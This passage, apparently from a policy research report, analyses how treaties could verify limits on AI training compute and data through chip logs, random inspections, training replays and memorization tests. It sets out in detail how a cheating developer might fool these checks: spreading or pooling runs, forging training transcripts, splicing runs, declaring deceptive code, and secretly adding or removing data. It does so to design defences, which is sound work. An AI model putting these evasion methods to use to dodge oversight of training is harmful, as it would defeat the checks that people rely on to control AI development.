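Inspectors draw physical chips, though, and those vary a lot in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 416,000 TPU v5e chips Google received in early 2024 had the combined computing power of about 83,000 H100s. A Prover with half its computing power in H100s and half in these TPUs would own about five TPUs for every H100. If inspectors were equally likely to draw any chip, about five out of six draws would land on TPUs, and each draw would be about a third as likely to find a run on the H100s as the formula predicts. The Verifier can fix this by drawing each chip with a probability proportional to its computing power, which requires the register to record every chip's model.

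### Spreading the run over time, chips or owners

A Prover might use fewer chips for longer, so that inspectors are less likely to draw one of them. But a longer run also has to survive more rounds of inspection. If the run takes $k$ times as long on $1/k$ as many chips, and every chip in it holds a snapshot, the chance of detection becomes

$$p_d(k) = 1-\left(1-\frac{b}{k}\right)^{ks}$$

where $b$ is the share of the Prover's chips that the original run would have used. Shavit computed this for values of $k$ up to 100 and shares up to 20%, and the chance of detection never fell by more than 5%. In the worst case, with a share of 20% and a very long run, it drops from 90% to about 87%. A Prover would hardly wait a hundred times longer for its model to gain that.

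Using more chips for less time doesn't help either. Each chip is then less likely to hold a snapshot, which sounds like an advantage, but the run takes the same total chip time and so produces the same expected number of snapshots. Spread over more chips, fewer of them land on a chip that already has one, so more chips carry evidence. Shavit proves this as a theorem. (His proof drops a factor from a derivative, but the result holds without the mistake.)

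Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data center at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Running at full speed in 16-bit precision, it could do the second half of a Grok 4-size training run in about four days. If its chips were all H100s, only 34% of them would log a snapshot in that time, but that is still 237,000 chips. Doing the same work in 30 days would take 96,000 chips, and 92,000 of them would log a snapshot.

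Pooling is harder to deal with. Several owners could each lend a few chips to one run, and Shavit worries especially about a government that forces its companies to take part. Suppose ten owners have 100,000 H100s each, and each supplies a tenth of the chips for the run in the worked example. A Verifier that audits one of them with 771 inspections a year has only a 21% chance of catching the run. Auditing all ten at that rate brings the chance back to 90% but takes about 7,700 inspections. Pooling therefore doesn't lower the chance of detection if the Verifier inspects the same fraction of every owner's chips. Shavit suggests treating all owners as one large Prover, which he thinks is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

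Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% is more than four million of the total 15 million H100-equivalents, and a Grok 4-size training run needs about 193,000 for 30 days. An agreement with only those five companies would therefore leave other owners with more than enough computing power for such a run.

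The company that trains a model may also not own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Those chips would require about 520 inspections a year for runs of Grok 4's size. OpenAI rents them, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so inspectors would have to go to those companies, while OpenAI would presumably hold the training transcripts.

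### How many inspectors?

Shavit estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. He assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. A 90% chance of detecting a training run above that threshold within 30 days would then require 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, about four per working day, 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

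His imagined stock equals 30 million H100s. The real stock may pass that around the end of 2026 if it keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. The table above then implies about 300 inspectors for 39 million H100-equivalents, or 590 if Provers train in 8 bits. For runs of Grok 4's size, it would take only 12 to 24 inspectors. These inspectors would read the logs and check the chips for tampering. Checking the transcripts would need other staff and a lot of computing.

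The workload also depends on where the chips are. Shavit would either send inspectors to the data centers or have the Prover ship the chips to a neutral site. Visits are cheaper when several of the chosen chips are in the same building, but the formula holds only if the Verifier first samples chips from the whole register and then travels to them. Suppose the Prover has ten equal data centers and runs the forbidden training in one of them. If inspectors instead visited one random site a month, they would have a 72% chance of reaching the right one within a year, however many chips they checked per visit.

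The Prover must not know in advance which chips inspectors will choose, or it could keep a forbidden training run off those chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker recommends inspections at short notice and at random times. To check for tampering, inspectors could pick a random sample of chips by identifier and ask the operator for access to them.

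### Runs just above the threshold

A Prover that goes only slightly over the threshold leaves few incriminating snapshots. Enough inspections to give a 90% chance of detecting a run at twice the threshold give only a 21% chance for a run 10% over it, a 68% chance for a run 50% over, and a 99% chance for a run at three times the threshold.

Shavit gives two reasons not to worry much about this gap. First, research suggests that loss falls at best logarithmically with compute, so a run that uses less than twice the limit may not gain much. Second, the Verifier can set $H$ at half the legal limit, which doubles the number of inspections. Inspections would then also turn up some lawful runs, and the Prover would have to show that those runs had stopped below the limit. If the Verifier wants to catch a run before it reaches the limit, it can lower $H$ further and inspect continuously.

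### Is one snapshot enough?

All these numbers assume that one snapshot exposes a run. That depends on a reliable test for false transcripts, which doesn't exist yet.

Snapshots from the same run share one training history, so a false transcript that explains one of them may explain the rest too. In that case, if a false transcript passes the test half the time, the chance of detection could never exceed 50%, and with the inspections in the example it would be 45%. Doubling the inspections would make up for the weak test if each snapshot gave the Verifier an independent chance to catch the false transcript. Since the snapshots share a history, the Verifier would do better to spend its money on testing transcripts than on opening more chips.

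Extra snapshots can still help, because a false transcript has to fit all of them. The run in the example leaves about 11,500 snapshots on different chips and at different times. In Shavit's procedure, the Prover reports hashes of its transcripts before the Verifier chooses which chips to inspect, so it can't fabricate transcripts that fit only the snapshots inspectors find. If the Verifier needed two chips with snapshots from the run as proof, it would have to make about 1,300 inspections a year instead of 770. Three chips would take about 1,800, and ten about 4,800. When the forbidden run is large, requiring more evidence takes relatively few extra inspections.

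Lost copies are a bigger problem for the arithmetic. The formula gives the Verifier just enough inspections to find an average of 2.3 incriminating chips over the whole run. If an agreement excused even one chip with missing copies in 770 inspections, a cheating Prover would use the excuse for an incriminating chip, and the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 67%. With three excused chips, it would fall to 20%.

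A missing copy should therefore at least trigger more inspections of the same cluster, similar to the step-by-step escalation that Baker and colleagues suggest. This would be a strong check because the neighbors of an incriminating chip probably worked on the same run. In the example, about 95% of them would hold a snapshot from that run.

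## How is a logged snapshot matched to a declared training run?

An inspector cannot tell from a snapshot of one weight shard what the model does, how many other shards it has or how long it had been training. To interpret the shard, the inspector uses the training transcript. By reporting the transcript, the Prover claims that the declared training produces a model containing that shard.

Shavit lists four obstacles the Verifier faces in testing that claim. Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original. The Prover will want to keep its data, weights and settings secret. Hardware noise makes even an honest rerun drift from the original. And the Prover may have built a false transcript that ends at exactly the right shard. Rerunning only a sample of the training reduces the compute, a tolerance for small differences allows for the noise, and a trusted cluster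 protects the Prover's secrets, but false transcripts remain an unsolved problem.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, devised the test that Shavit starts from. They wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to let a company check training work that it had handed to machines it didn't trust. The test works like this:

1. The Prover starts from random weights, or from an earlier model that has a valid proof of its own.
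2. It trains as usual and saves a checkpoint every $k$ gradient steps. It also records the settings, which data went into each step, and hashes of those data.
3. The Verifier checks that the starting weights look random and picks several pairs of neighboring checkpoints.
4. For each pair, the Verifier loads the earlier checkpoint $W_i$, runs the $k$ declared steps on the declared data and gets its own version of the later one, $W'_{i+k}$.
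5. The Verifier accepts the pair if the two versions are close enough:

$$\|W_{i+k}-W'_{i+k}\|_2<\epsilon$$

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) requires that repeating any update in the log from its recorded starting point produce weights within $\epsilon$ of the next recorded weights. The Verifier checks only a sample of the segments between checkpoints. A run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps has 1,000 segments, so replaying ten of them takes 1% of the original computation. Checkpoints that are further apart take less storage, but each replay is longer and the noise has more steps to grow.

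Jia and colleagues also argued that the test should be hard to cheat. A thief has the final weights but doesn't know the path that led to them. They calculated that working backward from the final weights, by inverting gradient descent, takes at least as much computation as training forward.

### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

A Prover that wants to hide a forbidden run is in a much better position than a thief, because it did the training and has the true transcript to work from. It may also be willing to spend more on a fake than the training cost; Shavit gives the example of a Prover that would pay double to get its forbidden model undetected. Showing that a fake costs as much as honest training would therefore deter the thief but not this Prover.

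Shavit calls the harder problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution would consist of rules for how the Prover trains and reports, and a test $V$ that the Verifier runs on the reported transcript. It would have to meet three conditions:

- $V$ accepts a true transcript with probability above $1-\delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is small, so that honest Provers rarely fail.
- $V$ takes at most time $J$.
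- No method that takes less than time $F$ can turn the true transcript into a fake that $V$ accepts with probability above $1-\delta_2$.

The Verifier wants $J$ to be small and $F$ and $\delta_2$ to be large, where $\delta_2$ is the minimum chance of catching a fake that took less than $F$ to make. A transcript counts as a fake only if it differs from the true one by more than a set margin, measured by the number of data points inserted or deleted or by a distance between the settings. These margins determine how much a Prover can misreport without the transcript counting as a fake, so an agreement would have to choose them to suit its rules. A margin of 1% of the data might be acceptable under a compute ceiling but too loose to enforce a ban on a small category of text.

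Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties of a declaration, faithfulness and uniqueness. A declaration is faithful if running the declared work gives the declared results. It is unique if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful declaration without doing that work. Replay tests faithfulness, but uniqueness needs further constraints, which are the weak part of the current designs.

They also think it might be easier than Shavit assumed to limit how much computing the Prover can use to build a fake. If the Verifier can account for all the time on the Prover's chips, the Prover can't secretly use a large amount of computing for this. The problem would then be closer to the original Proof-of-Learning. But a complete account of the Prover's chip time is hard to get.

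### Why a replay does not reproduce the hash

Computers round most of the numbers they work with, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits of the total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Rounded to two bytes, the total is 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

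An AI chip splits each operation among thousands of threads. Different types of chip split the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory change which thread finishes first. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software version, random seed and settings meant to force repeatable results, and still got different models. Software can force a fixed order on one type of chip, but this slows the computation. A trusted cluster would probably have fewer chips than the original run used, which would also change the order of the sums.

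Differences between a replay and the original run build up because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. A replay of a long segment will therefore almost never reproduce the logged hash, so the hash can only confirm that the Prover's stored shard is the one the chip recorded. To test the transcript, the trusted cluster replays the declared training from the last checkpoint before the snapshot up to the step at which the Prover says the chip took it. The cluster then cuts the same slice out of the resulting weights and checks that it is within $\epsilon$ of the stored shard. Every replay starts from a declared checkpoint, so the noise builds up over one segment at most.

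The tolerance gives a forger some room to alter weights. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, a distance reduces a huge list of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints may pass. If a shard has 4 billion weights and an honest replay shifts each of them by about a millionth, the total distance is about 0.063. A forger could produce the same distance by matching every weight but one exactly and shifting that one by 0.063, or 63,000 times the honest shift. Changing one weight may not help the forger, but the same total distance could also come from larger-than-honest changes to any small group of weights.

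### Removing the noise, or measuring it

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the noise by having the trainer calculate with more digits than the finished model needs, for example eight bytes per number for a four-byte model, and round after each intermediate step. The differences between chips are in the extra digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when two chips get results on either side of a rounding boundary, because one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded when a result was close to a boundary, and an auditor using another type of chip copies those choices.

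Researchers got identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip when they trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. When training can be reproduced exactly, a trainer and an auditor can compare hashes. Each builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints, and if the roots differ, they follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A third party can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who was wrong.

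Exact replay would also help with weight snapshots, because the rerun would reproduce the logged hash. An honest Prover that had lost its stored copy of a snapshot could then presumably recreate it. But the Prover would have to make its training exactly replayable from the start, and Chinchilla is about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 model in the experiment.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, allow for the noise between chips and try to measure it accurately. Their method is for customers who pay a provider to adapt an existing model. Before the work starts, someone runs the declared training on several types of chip and records how far the gradients differ. This sets a limit for each percentile of the differences, so the check can catch a large deviation in a few weights even when the average is small. The method compares gradients because later stages of an update can shrink a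 deviation before it reaches the weights. The provider commits to its results, and a committee then replays randomly chosen intervals of the training.

The tests covered language, vision and image-generation models on ten GPUs. The method wrongly rejected honest training less than 0.5% of the time in a fixed setup, and at most 1.1% of the time when its limits were reused for other data, input lengths or chips. It caught every test case in which the provider had dropped part of a batch, reused old gradients, trained at lower precision or tampered with the data. Another test used an attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them while trying to change how the model answered chosen inputs. This attacker always failed against the method, but got past the original Proof-of-Learning test even when the checker replayed single steps.

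This customer publishes the starting model, the data and the procedure before training begins, so the checkers know what the provider should have done. An arms-control Verifier would be in a weaker position because it has only the Prover's own account of the run, which may be false. Su and colleagues also assume that most of the committee is honest, leave out attacks on the optimizer state, and offer no privacy for the data in a dispute.

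In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) measured what replaying only samples of a training run fails to catch. They used much smaller models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights: a simple classifier, an image classifier and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. One scientist trains a model under a published plan and commits to checkpoints, and another replays ten randomly chosen 50-step segments. The error is the distance between the replayed and claimed weights, divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay. The main experiment covered 1,620 models, some trained honestly and some not.

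The replay caught every run with some gradient signs flipped or some training examples corrupted, because these changes affect every segment. Runs in which the trainer had skipped part of the work were harder to catch. If a share $s$ of the segments is fake and the Verifier draws $n$ segments at random, the run escapes detection with probability at most about $(1-s)^n$.

| Share of training skipped | Runs expected to pass ten replays, at most | Runs that passed |
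|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | none |

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that catching 95% of runs with a tenth of the work missing requires checking 29 segments. They also built a statistical test of the trainer's reported gradients, but no version of it could tell a partly skipped run from a complete one, because the trainer had replaced the missing statistics with copies of genuine ones plus a little noise.

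The full procedure wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the image classifier and no honest runs of the other two models. The image classifier's calculations were less repeatable, so its tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights had moved. One dishonest run passed because 35 of the 50 steps in the replayed segment were genuine, and its error of 0.58 was under that run's tolerance of 0.65.

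More replays also mean more false alarms. If an honest segment failed 0.5% of the time, 29 replays would wrongly reject about 13% of honest runs. A Verifier would have to repeat failed segments, perhaps on other hardware, before accusing anyone. Nguyen and colleagues did not test logs forged to survive replay, which a state would presumably try to produce.

### False transcripts

Researchers found ways to fake a Proof-of-Learning in the same year that it appeared. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) both describe logs that pass the test without the training they claim to record. The published attacks mostly exploit the error that the test tolerates. A forger can use them without running training backward, so they don't refute the calculation by Jia and colleagues that running it backward takes a lot of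 compute.

A Prover could also join segments of different runs and declare them as one. Each segment is real training and replays correctly except the one containing the false join. If that is one segment in 1,000, replaying ten random segments has a 1% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment. One test, which requires no training, checks that the weights never move unusually far between neighboring checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues note that their own procedure doesn't check that the segments form one continuous run ending at the submitted model. Comparing the hash of each segment's final weights with the hash of the next segment's starting weights would close this gap.

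A Prover could also declare one long run as several short ones. Under a ceiling of $10^{25}$ FLOP, a run of twice that size could appear as two lawful runs, the second supposedly starting from random weights that are really the result of the first. Shavit would require every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with an agreed random-number program, so that the Verifier can regenerate and compare them. The Prover can't realistically find a seed that produces trained weights, because a 32-byte seed allows only $2^{256}$ different starting points, a tiny fraction of the values that a shard can take. The same rule stops a Prover from claiming that an incriminating shard was only the random start of a new run.

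But developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model. For these runs, an agreement could adopt the original Proof-of-Learning's requirement that the starting model have its own valid proof. The Verifier could then follow the chain of proofs back to a randomly initialized model and add up the compute.

The Prover can also declare deceptive code. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train but copies finished weights out of its "data", and a replay would reproduce those weights perfectly. If the code followed the gradient-descent form that they also want for on-chip checks, the Verifier could run each function in isolation, connect the functions itself, and replace the Prover's gradient function with one it knows is correct. The Prover would then have to hide any trick in the model or the loss function, where the Verifier could concentrate its other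 checks.

Baker and colleagues list many further constraints that the Verifier could impose. Besides the optimizer state, it could require the replay to reproduce the model's intermediate results. It could also check that the model improves during training about as fast as published trends predict, that most gradients are not suspiciously alike, or that the model remembers the data it was just trained on. The published trends are imprecise, so an unusual but honestly declared run might fail that check. Few researchers have tested these constraints experimentally, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which would be enough.

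The Verifier has one advantage in that the Prover must commit to a transcript before it knows what tests the Verifier will run. Shavit suggests that Verifiers keep some tests secret, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't reveal all its methods of detecting nuclear activity. The Verifier could also ask for more detail, such as extra checkpoints between two declared ones. An honest Prover could recompute them in its own data center, but a forger might be unable to produce consistent ones.

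### What does a chip's log add?

In ordinary Proof-of-Learning, the Prover supplies every number that the Verifier checks. A chip's log adds numbers that the Prover can't change afterward, and Baker and colleagues include them in their list of constraints. No experiments appear to have measured how much harder this makes it to build a fake, but the inspection example gives some idea.

The forbidden run in that example leaves a snapshot somewhere in the cluster about every four minutes. The Prover commits to a transcript before the Verifier picks the chips, so a false transcript has to match all of these snapshots. A transcript with an invented path to the final weights would not match the shards logged along the way, and neither would one that replaced the forbidden stretch with a stretch of some lawful run.

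The log is much less useful against a transcript that contains the true weights but false data. Suppose the Prover trained on forbidden text, reports its real checkpoints, and claims that it used harmless text. Every logged shard will match the reported checkpoints. Only a replay can expose the lie, because training on the harmless text would produce different weights. If the Prover could find false data that produced nearly the right weights in every segment, extra snapshots from the chips would not help.

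Snapshots are therefore more useful for enforcing rules about the amount of compute than rules about data. A commitment to the training data, made before the first training step, would help enforce the data rules.

### Is one shard enough?

The replay produces a whole model, but the Verifier compares only one chip's slice of it with the snapshot. A forger might therefore build a false model with the right numbers in that slice and arbitrary numbers everywhere else.

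Shavit thinks that fooling a check of one logged shard is probably as hard as faking a whole transcript, as long as the shard contains weights from more than one layer. A forger who starts from nothing has to invent a training history for the smaller network inside the shard, which is the same kind of problem as faking a Proof-of-Learning. A forger who reuses the shard's true history but changes the rest of the model has to make the false layers pass exactly the right signals to the true ones at every step. The false layers also need a believable training history of their own, with a loss that falls over time. Shavit offers this as an intuition, not a proof, and it doesn't apply if engineers split the model so that a chip holds only part of a single layer.

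Snapshots from other chips should make this weakness less important. The transcript gives a value for every shard at every step, so a snapshot of a different shard an hour later provides another test of the same transcript. In a run with thousands of snapshots, the chips would probably record most parts of the model at least once. The weakness matters more for small runs that leave only a few snapshots.

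### The trusted cluster

A replay uses the Prover's weights, data and code, so Shavit's trusted cluster would have no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. The procedure would go like this:

1. The Prover regularly reports the hashes from its chips' logs. For each one, it adds hashes of the matching transcript.
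2. The Verifier decides which chips to inspect and which segments to replay. At this stage it sees only hashes and perhaps a few basic facts, such as the distance between neighboring checkpoints.
3. The Prover loads the real files for those segments into the cluster, which hashes them and checks that they match the reported hashes.
4. The cluster replays the segments, runs the Verifier's other tests and reports only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
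5. If the transcript passes, the cluster checks it against the rules, for example by running the finished model on agreed benchmarks or examining a random sample of the data.

A single "passed" or "failed" reveals very little about the Prover's data, but a Verifier with unlimited tests might learn something new from each one, so an agreement would probably have to limit their number. The Prover would also want to inspect the Verifier's programs before giving them access to its files, which conflicts with keeping the tests secret. Confidential Computing might resolve this conflict, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the results to a few bits.

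The cluster also has to be large enough to hold the model. At 16 bytes per weight, which includes gradients and optimizer state as in the earlier single-chip example, a model of Chinchilla's size fills the memory of 14 H100s before any intermediate results are stored. A model with a trillion weights fills 200. Replay on a cluster that size would also be slow, since a segment that took 3,800 chips ten minutes would take 200 chips more than three hours.

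Shavit thinks the two sides might need a separate cluster for each type of AI chip, since a replay on similar hardware has less noise. He also expects that keeping these clusters compatible with the Prover's machines could be quite difficult. He would therefore like tests that don't require any retraining, or that let the Prover do most of the work in its own data center.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

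A zero-knowledge proof might remove the need for a trusted cluster. This cryptographic method lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret inputs. The most useful proofs are short and take far less time to check than the calculation took to run. A Prover could publish hashes of its data and final weights and prove that the declared training on that data produces those weights. Anyone could then check the proof on an ordinary computer.

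The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. Shavit set the method aside in 2023 because it couldn't handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues reported that a recent system took 22 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image model, on a batch of 16 examples. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes proving training as substantially harder than proving a model's answers. Newer systems try to combine the proofs of many steps into one.

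Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that generating a proof takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step, and checking the finished proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The proofs cover only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. At 17 seconds a step, proving a million steps would take about 200 days, and a full training run updates far more weights in each step. The figures are their own measurements and deserve some caution, because long passages of the paper are about unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

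*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that the Prover's secret weights reach a stated value of the training objective on a public set of texts. This might help with a rule about capabilities, but it doesn't show what data or how much compute the Prover used.

Even a practical proof of training might not match a chip's log. Akgül and colleagues replace the chips' usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove. If a Prover trained normally and then proved an approximate version of the run, the weights in the proof would differ slightly from those in the snapshot, so their hashes would not match. The Verifier would again have to allow small differences in the weights, unless the Prover had trained in the proof's arithmetic.

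Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for smaller tasks. Shavit suggests using one to prove the distance between two hashed checkpoints. The Verifier could then check the whole transcript for suspicious jumps without seeing any weights, and use the trusted cluster only for the segments that look odd.

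## Can the log show which data were used?

A weight snapshot depends on the training data, but nobody can read the data from it. Each gradient step slightly adjusts the weights based on a whole batch, and a shard recorded after thousands of steps contains the sum of those adjustments. A transcript that combines real checkpoints with false data will match every logged shard, so the Verifier needs further evidence that links the declared data to the weights.

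In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, called this problem Proof-of-Training-Data. It resembles Proof-of-Training-Transcript, but the Verifier doesn't have to verify the settings. A Prover might lie about its data in several ways:

- **Substitution:** it reports a different dataset that would also lead to the real weights on replay.
- **Subtraction:** it claims to have trained on data that it skipped, such as safety examples.
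- **Addition:** it trains on everything it declares and also on something it doesn't.
- **Joining:** it presents pieces of separate runs as one run.

### Committing to the data in advance

Shavit suggests logging a hash of the data before training to stop the Prover from substituting a false list of data later. Suppose a run starts on 1 March. The Prover builds a Merkle tree over the settings and all the batches in order, and the firmware on each chip writes the 32-byte root to its log. On 9 March one chip records a snapshot of its shard of the weights. The Prover committed to its list of data eight days before that shard existed, so it could not have tailored a false list to match the shard, and a false list that was not tailored would fail the replay.

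The Prover could rehearse by training once on the forbidden text, using the resulting weights to construct false data, committing to those data and training again. But the chips would also take snapshots during the rehearsal, and the Prover would have no earlier commitment to account for them. The trick would work only if the rehearsal took place on chips that keep no log.

A hash hides the data, so the Verifier has to look at some of them to enforce a rule about content. It could pick items at random from the Merkle tree and have the trusted cluster examine them. If 1% of the items are forbidden, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.01% are forbidden, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 30,000. The commitment prevents the Prover from replacing forbidden items after it learns which items the Verifier picked.

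Developers often change their data in the middle of a run. Choi and colleagues sketch a version of the protocol for this case, in which the Prover commits to each new dataset before training on it.

### An order that depends on the data

Some of the published attacks on Proof-of-Learning use specially made data. A forger who knows the weights at some point in training can design a batch whose gradient pushes them in a chosen direction, or can get a similar effect by rearranging ordinary batches. Choi and colleagues prevent this by taking the choice of order away from the Prover. They compute a random seed from the dataset itself:

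$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{rand}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items in the dataset, $H$ is a hash function, and $\circ$ means joining strings end to end. The Prover chooses $s_{rand}$, a 32-bit number that lets it repeat an experiment with a different seed. Publicly agreed random-number programs turn the seed $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the data. The Verifier can recompute the seed from the items' hashes without seeing the items.

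If the Prover later changes a single comma in one document, the seed changes and so does the order of the whole dataset. In a run with 18 checkpoints, only about one item in 18 would still fall between the same two checkpoints. A Prover that designs a false dataset also can't know which weights the model will have when it reaches a given item, because the order depends on the finished dataset. This protection needs no trusted clock on the chip, so it could work with or without Shavit's logged commitment.

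Someone could still search for starting weights that happen to lead, after training on false data, to the real final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for ordinary neural networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the model does. A layer with 1,000 units has about $10^{2567}$ such arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. The chance of landing near one particular arrangement is therefore tiny, provided the arrangements lie far apart. Choi and colleagues do not prove that condition, and the argument fails for a model with only one linear layer, where every start leads to nearly the same weights.

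Baker and colleagues call the random order a powerful defense because it defeats any attack that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. They also mention a gap that Choi and colleagues had noted, which is that a forger might find data that push the weights in the same direction whatever their current values. Nobody was known to have a method for finding such data, and checking for suspiciously similar gradients should expose the forgery.

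### What a checkpoint shows about recent data

The seed helps only if the Verifier can tell which order the Prover really followed. Replay can show this for a few segments. Choi and colleagues found a much cheaper test that works on all of them. A model fits the data it has just seen slightly better than other data of the same kind, and the advantage fades as training goes on. They measure it for one item $d$ and one checkpoint $W$:

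$$M(d,W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d',W)\big] - L(d,W)$$

The Verifier subtracts the model's loss on the item from its average loss on validation data $D_v$, which the model never trains on. A positive result means that the model predicts the item better than it predicts comparable unseen text. The Verifier also checks the memorization delta, which is how much this difference has risen since the previous checkpoint. The validation data are the last items in the order set by the seed, so the Prover can't pick convenient ones.

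The main experiment trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The run took 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. For each stretch of data, average memorization peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. The peak was small, at most about 0.06 on a loss of more than 3, but it was easy to see when averaged over many items. It was still visible in tests on only 1% of the data, and it disappeared when the checkpoints were compared with a false order. It also appeared in a model that went through the same data twice.

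To check the order, the Verifier samples items from a declared segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole training set. If the order is false, about half should. A false order would produce a count of 70 or more out of 100 about once in 25,000 tests. The Verifier can pool the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs only a few items from each. The test can place an item in a segment but not at an exact step, so the Prover has to save at least two checkpoints for each pass through the data.

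The effect also appeared in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released the exact order of the training data. It was stronger in the models with 410 million and 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. It weakened toward the end of training, when the steps get smaller. In the last 18 checkpoints of the 70-million-weight model, the jumps for training data and validation data were almost the same, though the 1-billion-weight model still showed a clear pattern at that stage.

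These tests need the whole model, because one shard isn't enough to compute a loss. The chips in Shavit's scheme take snapshots at independent times, so the shards they log don't form a complete model from any single training step. The Verifier would have to run the tests on the Prover's declared checkpoints and use the logged shards to confirm that those checkpoints are real. Choi and colleagues estimate that, at a sampling rate of 1%, the tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting replays.

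### Removed data

If the Prover skipped part of a segment, the skipped items should look like validation data. The Verifier ranks the jumps for the validation items, finds the value that marks the bottom tenth, and counts what share of the segment's items fall below it. Dividing that share by the validation data's own share gives

$$\lambda = \frac{F(\text{segment})}{F(\text{validation})} \ge \kappa$$

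where $\kappa$ is the fraction that the Prover skipped. Suppose only 1% of the items in an honest segment fall below the mark, compared with 10% of the validation items. Then $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the Prover skipped at most a tenth of the segment. If it skipped half, the skipped half contributes 5% and the rest another 0.5%, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.55.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with 5%, 50% and 95% of the data missing. By testing 1% of the items, they could distinguish even the 5% cases from honest training. But $\lambda$ is only an upper limit, so a high value shows that data may be missing and gives the Verifier a reason to replay the segment. In the late checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, about a tenth of the items in every segment fell below the mark, just as in the validation data. The limit there is close to 100%, and the test can't distinguish an honest segment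 from one that the Prover skipped entirely.

The derivation also assumes that the Prover drops items at random. A Prover that claimed to have used safety examples but dropped only those would break this assumption, because the dropped items might not resemble the validation data.

### Added data

Extra data are harder to find because the Verifier doesn't know what to test for. The model was still trained on all the declared data in the right order, so it passes the memorization tests. In the GPT-2 experiment, the Prover added 50% more web text to one segment, and the memorization test showed nothing unusual.

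The distance between the two neighboring checkpoints did show the addition. It was visibly larger than usual because more training moves the weights further. The same happened when the researchers added only 5% more data but used computer code from GitHub, which differs from web text. Replaying the altered segments confirmed the addition, because the resulting weights did not match the saved ones.

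| Lie | What Choi and colleagues simulated | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 5%, 50% or 95% of the data missing | Upper limit $\lambda$, then replay |
| Addition, same kind of text | 50% more in one segment | Weights moved too far, then replay |
| Addition, different kind of text | 5% more in one segment | Weights moved too far, then replay |
| Joining two runs | Switch to another run after checkpoint 9 | Weights jumped, and the model showed no trace of earlier data |
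| Smoothing over a join | Invented checkpoints between two real ones | No memorization of the declared data |

The Prover could remove as much data as it adds so that the weights move a normal distance, but then the subtraction test should catch the removal. It could also add a little data to every segment so that none stands out, so the protocol includes replaying a few randomly chosen segments to learn how far the weights should normally move.

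Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition to a small number of segments would escape these tests. The tests can't detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that a developer can plant with a few examples. A Prover might also use a lower learning rate than it declares, which would shrink the weight changes that the tests look for. Choi and colleagues leave that attack for future work and don't give a minimum size for an addition that the tests would catch. In a run of ten trillion tokens, an addition of a tenth of a percent would be ten billion tokens, more than their whole GPT-2 run.

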